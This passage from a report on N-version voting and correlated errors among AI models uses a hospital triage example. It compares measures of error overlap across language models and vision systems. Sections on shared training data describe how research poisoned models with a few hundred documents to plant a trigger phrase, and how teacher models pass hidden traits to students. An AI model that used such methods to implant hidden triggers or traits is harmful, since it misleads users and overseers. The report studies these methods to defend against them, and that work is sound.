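The lone bad program resembles one faulty update among sound versions. Suppose the hospital updates one of its three triage assistants, which then starts missing dissections. If the other two still recognise them, the vote masks the defect, however bad the update is. Engineers could also tell from the repeated disagreements which assistant to roll back.

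This protection depends on the other two assistants being right about the patients the updated one gets wrong. If one of them already misses a particular kind of dissection, the faulty update creates a majority that misses it. If the defect is in something all three assistants received, such as a new system prompt, it resembles the circumcircle mistake, and voting will do little about it.

Comparing the programs' outputs could still have exposed the circumcircle mistake in most cases. The mistake made the majority wrong in 5,406 groups of three programs, but 4,590 of those groups included one sound program, which would have disagreed with the other two. A system that raised an alarm at every disagreement would have missed the mistake only in the remaining 816 groups, about 5% of all possible groups.

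Choosing one good program would have worked as well for a buyer as voting. All eleven admitted programs from one agent system, OpenAI's Codex, passed every one of the million tests. But identifying them as good required running those tests and having a reliable reference program to check the results against.

### When the specification is at fault

Separate teams usually work from the same specification, so a mistake in it can reach every version. Voting cannot detect a wrong requirement that all the programs follow correctly. Tests will miss it too if their expected answers come from that specification.

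The experiments differ on how often faults come from the specification. Knight and Leveson used a specification that an earlier project had corrected, and they attributed none of the common faults to it. Ron and colleagues say they could trace most errors to weaknesses in that specification. This seems too strong for the circumcircle mistake, because the condition is unambiguous as they describe it. The condition is whether the points fit inside a circle, and the programs used the wrong geometry. Their better example of a weakness is a condition on angles that programmers can implement in two ways, which are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the prescribed rounding. The students who compared cosines in the 1980s had trouble with the same rounding rule.

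The NASA teams began with a faulty specification and received corrections while writing their programs. Cai and colleagues used the corrected version and credit it for part of their better results, but their teams were also larger, worked in a different language and had more recent training. According to Shape of Code, no known published study isolates the effect of sharing a specification.

Writing two specifications and comparing them before programming starts can reduce the risk. Knight and Leveson describe a project that did this with formal mathematical methods. They also mention an experiment by Kelly and Avizienis that used three specification languages. The same person wrote all three specifications, however, so a misunderstanding could have carried over from one to the next.

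Building several versions of a program can reveal gaps in the specification if the programmers fill them differently. In *Jas*, Hickey (2026) describes using AI assistance to build five versions of a drawing application from one specification. When a user reduced a colour's saturation to zero and then raised it again, two versions restored the original colour and two turned it red. Hickey corrected the specification, which had not defined the right behaviour. He reports that most such gaps became apparent as soon as he had a second version to compare with the first.

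A majority vote would have been a poor way to settle these differences. In a similar case, involving the amounts of ink in a printed colour, three of the four desktop versions discarded the user's colour when black reached 100%, but Hickey decided that the fourth, which kept it, was right. The disagreements showed him where the specification was incomplete, but he had to decide how to complete it.

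### Measuring independence across many problems

Ron and colleagues' findings all concern a single small program. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, published a month later, covers 224 programming-contest problems. The researchers asked twelve language models for solutions in five programming languages, using three kinds of prompt, and discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests. They excluded problems that were too easy or too hard for most models.

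Redundancy effectiveness is the share of the possible gain that voting delivers. It is calculated from three reliability figures, where reliability is the share of problems on which a program, or a group of programs voting together, passes every test.

1. *R*₁ is the average reliability of the individual programs in the group.
2. *R*ᵥ is the reliability that the group achieves by majority vote.
3. *R*ᵢ is the reliability that the vote would achieve if failures were independent. To find it, the researchers take the share of tests that each program fails, calculate the probability that a majority passes one test, and raise that probability to the power of the number of tests.

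Redundancy effectiveness is then

(*R*ᵥ − *R*₁) / (*R*ᵢ − *R*₁).

The researchers add up the gains over many groups before dividing, because the ratio is unstable when there is little room for improvement.

Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Redundancy effectiveness was 0.43 with three programs and 0.44 with five, so voting delivered less than half of the possible gain, and adding programs hardly changed that. The choice of model made the most difference, as the figures for votes of three show:

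| What the programs had in common | Same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 |

*R*ᵢ is calculated as if every test were equally likely to make a given program fail. Real tests vary in difficulty, and in Eckhardt and Lee's model this variation makes programs fail together. A low score therefore shows that voting helped less than it would have if the programs had failed independently, but it doesn't show whether they made the same mistake or made different mistakes on the same hard tests.

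A similar ratio for the 48 programs of Ron and colleagues, calculated from mean failures, is about 0.66, but it falls to about 0.21 without the worst program. So the measure can look good just because the pool contains one very bad version that is easily outvoted. The researchers also recommend measuring the best single model first. Their most reliable pairing of models reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS, the stronger of the two, reached 0.98 alone. They did not test the largest models available. Contest problems also have much clearer specifications than most real software, which should make shared misunderstandings less likely.

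They also examined about 650 of the faulty programs to find out what had gone wrong. One problem was to work out which values on a grid were connected. For this problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them made the same basic mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, instead of its layout. The mistake caused different programs to fail different tests. Two programs can therefore have few joint failures in testing and still contain the same error, which other inputs might trigger in both at once.

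## How far the errors of AI models overlap

Knight and Leveson compared programs by running them all on the same inputs. Researchers compare AI models the same way. They mostly use multiple-choice exams, because a computer can then immediately tell whether two models made the same mistake. The results are closer to the hospital's situation than the results for programs, since its triage assistants are also AI models, but the assistants work from nurses' notes rather than exam questions.

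### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure of overlap is the joint error rate, the share of inputs on which both models are wrong. Researchers also measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, since a voter cannot detect errors on which the models agree. On a question with four options, two wrong models would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose independently and the three wrong options were equally attractive. With ten options, they would do so a ninth of the time.

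How often two models agree mostly reflects how accurate they are. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right on 81% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy are both right on only 25%. The accurate pair looks much more alike, although the errors are independent in both pairs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses these figures to explain why a measure of similarity has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

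An older measure, error consistency, makes this correction. Let *c* be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and *e* the share expected if their errors were independent. Error consistency is then

(*c* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

Error consistency is 0 for independent errors and 1 for models that always fail on the same questions. In the hospital's test of 10,000 cases, the old and new versions of the assistant were both right or both wrong on 95%. If their errors were independent, two versions with accuracies of 90% and 93% would agree in this way on 0.90 × 0.93 + 0.10 × 0.07, or 84.4%, of cases. Their error consistency is therefore (0.95 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844), or 0.68.

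Error consistency treats two different wrong answers as agreement, even though a voter would notice the difference. Goel and colleagues therefore propose a measure called CAPA, short for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form but uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options:

1. For each question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This gives the chance that they would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average over all questions takes the place of *c*.
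2. Calculate the agreement expected from independent models that put the same average probability on the right option and spread the rest evenly over the wrong ones. This takes the place of *e*.

Comparing models by the probabilities they give each answer avoids exaggerating small differences. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models choose different answers even though their probabilities are almost identical.

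### What the overlap costs

As an illustration, suppose two assistants choose among four options and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions, and they give the same wrong answer on a third of those, or 1.3% of all questions. If instead both are wrong on 12% of questions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the voter misses a shared error on 7.2% of all questions.

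| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Answers differ, so the voter raises an alarm | 34.7% | 20.8% |
| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | 2.0% | 9.1% |
| CAPA, counting only the chosen answers | 0 | 0.40 |

Undetected errors are 5.4 times as common in the second case, although neither assistant has become less accurate. The number of alarms also falls by two-fifths, so a hospital that judged the pair by how rarely they disagree would mistakenly think it had improved.

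The assumed overlap is realistic. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* tested sixteen models on 874 questions from Polish medical licensing exams. Pairs of models tended to get the same questions right, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.58. For two models with 80% accuracy, a correlation of 0.5 means that both get the same question wrong 12% of the time. The models date from the time of GPT-4o, which scored highest at 84%. The figure of 60% comes from a much larger comparison.

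### Hundreds of models on two leaderboards

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) takes most of its data from two leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. One leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, provided 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. The other, Stanford's Helm, provided 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

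When two models on Helm were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On Hugging Face, the average was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance, which is lower because most questions there have ten options. Relative to chance, the overlap was greater on Hugging Face. Models agreed more often than chance predicts in every pair on Hugging Face and in 97.5% of pairs on Helm.

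Kim and colleagues used regression to find which characteristics went with more agreement between two models when both were wrong. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and having the same base architecture added about 8. On Helm, where many models are proprietary and information about their architectures is not consistently available, coming from the same company added only 2 points. Accuracy made a bigger difference there. They estimated that two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree about 14 points more often when both are wrong than two average models do, compared with about 5 points more often on Hugging Face.

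These characteristics leave much of the variation unexplained. Google's text-unicorn and a model from another company, Writer's Palmyra X V3, were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions and gave the same answer to 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A hospital that had bought both for diversity would have had something close to two copies of the same model.

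### Better models, more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both sets of questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

One possible explanation is that accurate models get only the hardest questions wrong, and that those questions have one especially tempting wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. But CAPA's estimate of chance agreement assumes that all wrong options are equally attractive, so CAPA still counts agreement on a tempting option as similarity between models. A mistake in the answer key would also inflate the measured similarity, because accurate models would all be marked wrong for giving the same right answer.

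In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured how often models share errors after accounting for tempting wrong answers. They ran 38 models, including GPT-5.6 and a version of Grok, five times each on questions from ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question draws wrong models to the same answer, and counted only agreement beyond that level. The average pair still shared more errors than chance would produce.

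This correction helps find pairs that are unusually alike, but it should not reassure the hospital. A patient whose dissection both assistants miss is no safer if most other models would have missed it too, so the uncorrected rate of shared errors is the measure of the danger.

Tieman and Markou also tried to predict overlap without an answer key. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts and ran pairs of answers through a compression program. If two texts compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. After correcting for similarity that came only from using the same characters equally often, they found that models whose answers shared fewer patterns made fewer of the same mistakes on the benchmarks. Their corrected measure of overlap fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar. When they compared the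 answers by meaning instead, overlap was nearly the same at both ends of the range (0.141 and 0.139). So two assistants that give their advice in different terms may well miss the same patients. The link with compression is also weak, with a rank correlation of about −0.2, and a hospital that has old cases with known outcomes can measure the overlap directly.

A language model is also a less reliable checker of models that make similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues show that a model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. In one comparison by Goel and colleagues, a large model in the Qwen family graded a much smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the Llama model did better, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

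### How much a panel of models is worth

Some researchers express overlap as an effective number of votes. If the errors of *n* models have an average correlation of ρ, the formula is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine language models judging test items together were worth about 2.2 independent judges by this measure. The formula implies an average correlation of about 0.39. At that correlation, any number of judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones.

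The effective number can have the same problem as raw agreement. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) calculates that five models classifying software were worth 1.6 independent evaluations, but it bases this on all their answers, whether right or wrong. Five perfect models would always agree, so they would count as one.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, but the votes did not reliably identify which one.

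The joint error rate of pairs has the best support among the measures that researchers use to choose models for a vote. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that all five measures it examined were partly measuring accuracy. Once it adjusted for accuracy, only the joint error rate was still consistently linked to how much voting helped in groups of three models.

When models' predictions are combined, the independence of their errors can matter more than their individual accuracy. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) trained a program to combine the predictions of fifteen models. The program gave more weight to models whose errors differed from the rest, and almost no extra weight to the most accurate ones. But the least accurate of the 21 models in *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, were wrong too often to be much use in a majority vote, even though they had the most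 distinctive patterns of success and failure.

### Successive releases of one model

The previous release is the most convenient second version, because the hospital already has it. How many errors it shares with the new release depends partly on how the developer built the new one. Kim and colleagues report that Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which can read images, and its text-only predecessor Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. They attribute this to Meta having built the newer model on a text-only one.

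*Feedback Friction* (2025) found less overlap in errors between Llama 3.3 and two models from the next generation, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. On AIME, a mathematics competition, all three models failed five of the 14 questions that at least one of them failed, or 36%. The share was 6.9% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.7% on multiplication of five-digit numbers.

The paper presents the low figures as a sign that the models have distinct weaknesses. They may, but the ratio doesn't account for how often models would fail together by chance. Three independent models that each fail 10% of questions would all fail together on 0.4% of the questions that at least one of them fails. So a ratio of 0.7% could be above chance, depending on how accurate the models are.

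Even a large overlap doesn't make the previous release useless as a fallback, because rolling back still repairs the regressions.

### Vision systems

Engineers who combine several vision models call the approach N-version machine learning. In 2019 Fumio Machida of the University of Tsukuba applied two measures to it, coverage and certainty. Coverage is the share of inputs on which at least one model is right, and certainty is the share on which all of them are right. For a pair of models, coverage is 1 minus the joint error rate.

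*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) adapted the two measures to systems that must find several objects in one image. Suppose an image contains a person, a bicycle and a dog. If two models both find the person, but only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, coverage is two-thirds and certainty is one-third. A voting rule cannot do better than the coverage because it cannot recover an object that every model missed.

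A test in a driving simulator used 2,000 images from each of five cameras. Coverage was 0.806 with one model and one camera, 0.903 with the same model and all five cameras, and 0.956 with five different models sharing one camera. The test put the extra cameras at some disadvantage, because they sat to the side but it scored them on the objects visible from the centre.

Coverage also depended on which models were combined. FCOS and SSD, two detectors with different architectures, together had a coverage of 0.929, while three detectors from a single family, YOLO, reached only 0.869. Nagao and Machida conclude that diverse architectures cover more errors, which holds for their best combinations. But SSD and YOLOv5n, which also have different architectures, had the lowest coverage of all 21 pairs, at 0.842.

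High coverage did not guarantee a better system either. On the usual accuracy score for object detection, which runs from 0 to 1, FCOS alone scored 0.570. Adding SSD and accepting every detection from either model lowered the score to 0.551, because this also kept both models' false detections. The best single model scored 0.588, and a combination of four models that kept objects that at least two of them found scored 0.609.

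### Which differences matter most

The most systematic comparison of what makes models fail differently is an older one, on image classifiers. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, trained or collected 82 models and compared them with a standard network called ResNet-50. For most comparisons they used only models with an accuracy between 74% and 78%, so that differences in quality would not distort the result. They then counted the images that only one model of each pair classified correctly. From the smallest effect to the largest, the differences ranked as follows:

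1. the random starting weights
2. training settings, such as how fast the weights change
3. the architecture
4. the training objective, meaning what training rewards the model for
5. the training data

ResNet-50 classified 76.5% of images correctly, and ALIGN, which was trained on different data with a different objective, classified 75.5% correctly. Together they classified 83.4% correctly. Models trained on different data also did better on different kinds of images. A model called CLIP did better on man-made objects, while ResNet-50 did better on nature. Models that differed only in architecture did not specialise in this way.

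The ranking is less certain at the top than at the bottom. Only two models differed from ResNet-50 in objective alone, and the models that differed most from it tended to differ in both objective and data, so the two effects are hard to separate. The combined systems gave more weight to the more confident model, which a simple majority vote does not do. That helps explain how adding a version of CLIP that was right on only 63.3% of images raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.7%.

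The evidence for language models comes from studies that used different tests, so only figures from the same study are comparable. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared three kinds of panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) trained two judges from the same base model with different random seeds, which set the random choices made during training.

| What differs | Study | Measured overlap |
|---|---|---|
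| Only the random choice of words | *LLMs as a Jury* | Error correlation 0.68 |
| The model, within one family | *LLMs as a Jury* | Error correlation 0.52 |
| The model family | *LLMs as a Jury* | Error correlation 0.47 |
| The random seed | *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Error correlation 0.36 to 0.39, against an average of 0.24 between different models |
| The company | Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer 2 to 7 points less often |
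| The architecture | Kim and colleagues | Same wrong answer 8 points less often |

Using a different model helps more than asking the same one again, but choosing one from another family adds little. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more like those of a judge from Google's Gemma family than those of a smaller Qwen model. The benefit of using a different model also shrinks among the strongest models. *LLMs as a Jury* compared panels of equally accurate leading models with repeated answers from one model. On two hard benchmarks, the panels' accuracy ranged from 0.8 points lower to 3.6 points higher.

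Language models differ less in the ways that mattered most in vision, since nearly all of them learn to predict text and much of that text is the same. A model's errors may overlap less with a person's than with another model's. In the Polish exam study, the correlation between models' results was at least 0.39, but between models and human candidates it was only 0.09 to 0.13. Triage nurses may differ from exam candidates, so the hospital would have to check this on its own patients, which would take many cases. If the nurse and the assistant each miss 10% of dissections and their errors are independent, they will both miss only about ten of every thousand dissections.

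## How shared data, architecture and infrastructure spread one defect

Exam results show how often two models make the same mistake, but not how both came to make it. The hospital needs to know the cause because it determines which versions are still sound. Suppose all three of its triage assistants begin telling nurses that patients with dissections can wait. If the cause is a sentence in their shared system prompt, restoring yesterday's prompt will fix the problem, but adding a fourth assistant with the same prompt will not help. If the cause is a set of web pages that all three developers collected, restoring the old prompt will probably do little, and the hospital needs an assistant whose training data did not include those pages.

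The table lists six points where a defect can enter. The last column names a version that would still be sound if the defect entered only there.

| Where the defect enters | Versions that share it | A version that would still lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Web training data | Every model that learned from the same pages, whichever company built it | A model trained before the pages appeared, or on data without them |
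| Synthetic data from a common teacher model | Every model trained on the teacher's output, often most strongly those with the teacher's base model | A model trained without that output |
| Human preference data or reward signals | Every model post-trained with them | A model post-trained on other people's ratings |
| A common base model | All its descendants, including earlier releases | A model built on a base that lacks the defect |
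| A shared prompt | Every model that receives it | The same model with the previous prompt |
| A shared inference library, compiler or chip | Every model that runs on it, old or new | The same weights on a different serving stack |

An older checkpoint helps only if the developer saved it before the defect entered the weights.

### Web pages and purchased data

Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, so models from competing companies learn from many of the same pages. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small, fixed number of bad pages can be enough to implant a defect, however much good text surrounds them. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and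 added a set number of harmful documents to the training text. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents were no less effective in the largest model, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and they made up only 0.00016% of its training data.

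The experiment also shows a common-cause failure, in which models with different sizes and random starting weights all acquired the same defect from the same documents. Ordinary tests could easily miss it, because the models behaved normally unless the phrase appeared. A voter might have caught this defect, since random gibberish from three models would differ. But if all three had learned from the documents to answer "can wait", their answers would have matched and the voter would not have detected the defect.

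The study covers a few narrow behaviours, and more complex ones may need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the defect survives realistic post-training, and in one of their experiments further training on clean text weakened it. Their largest model is small by current standards. The documents were made deliberately and all pushed the model in the same direction. Accidental mistakes in medical articles are less uniform, so the figure of 250 is little help in estimating how many of those would mislead a triage assistant.

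Data bought for post-training can spread a defect in the same way. Souly and colleagues found that here too the number of bad examples mattered more than their share, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. If two developers buy ratings from the same contractor, both assistants may learn its raters' dislike of needless emergency referrals. Many developers also train a reward model, which learns to predict the ratings and then scores an assistant's answers during training. Any bias in it can reach every assistant it scores. The base model would lack this defect, but it only continues text, so it would make a poor triage assistant. The hospital's practical alternative is an assistant whose developer used different raters.

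### Data written by another model

Developers also train models, called students, on text written by another model, called the teacher. If the teacher labels tearing chest pain as a muscle strain, its students can learn the wrong label whatever base model they come from. A doctor could find that mistake by reading the training data, but in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues showed that a teacher can also pass on a trait that does not appear in the text.

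*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers give the teacher an instruction such as "You love cats" and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and train a student on the rest, without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student then names cats more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that training on unrelated data also gave a student its teacher's ability to predict the outputs of an arbitrary small neural network.

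In the experiments by Cloud and colleagues, the trait passed from teacher to student only when both had the same base model. Their explanation is that each training step adjusts the student's weights slightly so that its numbers become more like the teacher's. If both models started from the same weights, this adjustment also tends to move the student towards the teacher in other respects, including its favourite animal. A student with different starting weights can match the numbers in some other way. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argues that both models need the same internal structures linking a bias to a pattern of numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested Qwen and OLMo, an open model from another developer, on each other's numbers and found no transfer in either direction for cats, dogs or tigers.

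Later experiments found weaker transfer between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo used two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo. The developers had released several variants of each, so the researchers could change the starting weights and the training data separately. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows the share of students that preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, followed by the median rise in preference among those students, in percentage points.

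| What teacher and student share | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the same model) | 97%, 35.3 points | 86%, 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47%, 6.0 points | 37%, 2.1 points |
| Training data only | 16%, 1.9 points | 48%, 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19%, 0.8 points | 37%, 2.5 points |

For Pythia, different training data means the same text in a different order, while for OLMo it means a different collection of text. Some transfer occurred in every row, but it was strong only when teacher and student were the same model. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability.

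The advantage of a different base model largely disappears when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. Developers increasingly use this method in post-training. When Tang and colleagues tried it, students that shared the teacher's base model were not consistently more or less likely to acquire the trait than other students, and a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. They also cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose. So if one of the hospital's vendors trained its assistant on another vendor's output, different base models would reduce the risk of a shared defect in some cases but not remove it.

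Filtering the data is also difficult. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that the trait passes mainly through the few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different numbers. A developer could remove most of the effect by leaving those positions out of training, but finding them requires comparing teachers with different traits. Testing the teacher isn't enough either, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with similar measured preferences could pass on very different amounts, depending on how the preference appeared in the teachers' training documents.

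Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. In their experiments, it depended on the settings of LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model instead of all its weights, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find the effect when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters. Both studies mostly concern harmless preferences, so it is still unclear how dangerous the effect would be in a medical assistant.

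### Separating architecture from data

The teacher and student have the same architecture in every row of the table above, but most of the transfer disappears when they are different models. So shared architecture matters much less than shared weights for this kind of defect.

It is harder to tell why models share ordinary mistakes. Kim and colleagues list a shared architecture among the factors that drive correlated errors. But many open models are adapted from a few base models, so two models with the same architecture often share a base model and its training text too. Comparing models by company has a similar problem, because one company's models may share architecture, data and raters. When accurate models from different companies make the same mistakes, the cause could be the web pages they all learned from or questions that have a tempting wrong answer.

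Vision researchers were better able to separate the effects of data and architecture, and they found that changing the training data made errors differ more than changing the architecture did. To do the same for language models, researchers would have to train one architecture on several bodies of text and several architectures on one body of text, then compare the errors. Few can afford this for large models, and companies seldom disclose their training data. Even the small-model experiments don't isolate the effect of architecture. Tang and colleagues found some transfer between Pythia and OLMo, but those models also differ in size, starting weights and training text. The poisoning study held the documents fixed and varied model size. It showed that a different size gave no protection, but it did not compare fundamentally different architectures.

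A hospital that wants assistants with different defects would therefore learn more from asking vendors about base models and training data than about architecture.

### Prompts and serving software

A shared prompt can affect models that have nothing else in common. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of GPT-3.5 the same instruction to add a joke, but told each to prefer a different animal. They combined the copies' predictions word by word, accepting only changes that both supported. On their own, the copies named their preferred animals 64 to 75 percentage points more often than a copy without the instruction. The combined model named them only 2.3 points more often, but it still told the joke in at least 95% of completed answers. Combining versions in this way filters out an instruction that only one of them receives, but keeps an instruction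 that they all receive, even if it is faulty.

A prompt can also activate a defect already in the weights. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. At one setting, the Qwen model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from its training, but in 13% with no system prompt. A hospital that tests its assistants without the prompt they use on the ward could therefore miss a defect that they all show in practice.

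Three assistants from different vendors may run their models on the same inference libraries, compilers and chips. A compiler bug caused wrong outputs from Anthropic's models in 2025. If such a fault makes each model pick unlikely words, the models will probably produce different nonsense and the voter will raise an alarm. But if shared software cuts off the end of the nurse's notes, none of the assistants will receive the line about pain moving to the back, and all three may well produce the same answer, that the patient can wait.

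deVadoss and Artzt, who recommend different hardware for each model, also want the models isolated so that one cannot corrupt another. They give the example of the Space Shuttle, which had four computers working in step and a fifth, independent one as a backup. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, however, and there seem to be no published measurements of how often shared serving software makes different language models fail together. The hospital can look for such faults by running the same weights on two serving stacks. Since the weights are identical, any difference beyond normal random variation points to the software or hardware.

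### Giving each voter its own share of the data

Developers can limit the effect of bad data by ensuring that no two models in a voting group train on the same example. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a fixed rule divides the training examples into separate shares, one model trains on each share, and the models vote. The rule assigns each example based only on the example itself, so adding a bad example does not move any others to a different share. Training must also give the same result every time it runs on the same data, because otherwise a model's vote could change even though its share had not.

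The method guarantees that a certain number of bad examples cannot change the outcome of a vote. For example, nine triage models might vote on a patient, with seven classifying the case as "urgent" and two as "can wait".

1. Adding or removing one training example affects one share, and so at most one model.
2. In the worst case, that model switches from "urgent" to "can wait". The winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one, so the margin falls by two, from 7–2 to 6–3.
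3. A second bad example can make it 5–4, and "urgent" still wins. Only a third can reverse the result, to 4–5.

The vote therefore tolerates two bad examples. In general, if the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, the number of changes that the vote certainly tolerates is

(*n*₁ − *n*₂ − *t*) / 2, rounded down,

where *t* is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Suppose instead that six models say "urgent", two say "can wait" and one gives a third answer. Two bad examples could produce a 4–4 tie, so the vote tolerates two if ties go to "urgent" and one if they go to "can wait". Altering an example counts as two changes, because it removes the old example and adds a new one, possibly in a different share.

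Unlike the voting arithmetic for *p* and β, this argument requires no assumptions about the probability or independence of errors. It covers accidents as well as attacks. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the argument also covers defects that only a special input activates, provided the attacker had to alter the training data to create them. But it guarantees only that the bad examples don't change the nine models' answer, which may have been wrong anyway.

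The method reduces accuracy because each model learns from much less data. Levine and Feizi tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images. The last column gives the number of changes that at least half of all test images tolerate while the vote remains correct.

| Number of models | Images per model, on average | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
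|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | None, since the vote is right on fewer than half |

Adding models raises the largest possible guarantee, which is half the number of models, but here it made the models so inaccurate that the actual guarantee shrank. Models need fewer examples to learn to recognise handwritten digits. With 1,200 models and 60,000 training images, the vote was right 96% of the time and tolerated 448 changes by the same measure.

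*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the method's guarantees somewhat by using each example to train several models according to a fixed plan. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues from an unproved conjecture that both versions are already within a constant factor of the best possible, if they use the learning algorithm that needs the least data.

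Sharing part of the training can restore most of the accuracy. Levine and Feizi also tried a variant in which every model used features learned from all the images, and only the labels were divided among the models. A vote of 50 models was then right on 91% of CIFAR-10 images, and a vote of 1,000 was right on 89%. But the guarantee covered only wrong labels, and a defect in the images could still reach every model.

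### Dividing the data of a language model

A guarantee against 250 harmful documents would require a margin of at least 500 votes, and so at least 500 models. The largest model in the study by Souly and colleagues was trained on 260 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Dividing these among 500 models would leave each with 520 million. At the study's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, which would be one five-hundredth of the original size and far too weak for triage.

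Splitting the training data among only a few models might still give useful protection, though without a guarantee. The guarantee assumes that a single bad document can control a model, but in the poisoning experiments 100 were not enough. If 250 documents were spread evenly over five models, each would receive only 50, although an attacker could respond by writing more.

Dividing the data has two further drawbacks for the hospital. First, if the full training text contains, say, 1,000 detailed accounts of dissection, each of 500 models would be trained on about two. Most models might then miss the condition, which would make the vote wrong too. Second, if medical articles everywhere describe a warning sign wrongly, every share will contain the error, so dividing the data would not help.

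Voting is also harder when the output is text. A language model chooses each word based on the words before it, so one changed word can alter the rest of the answer. If the models vote on one token at a time, the guarantee for a sentence is only as strong as the guarantee for its weakest token, and every model has to wait for each vote before continuing. Voting on whole phrases may split the votes among different wordings of the same answer.

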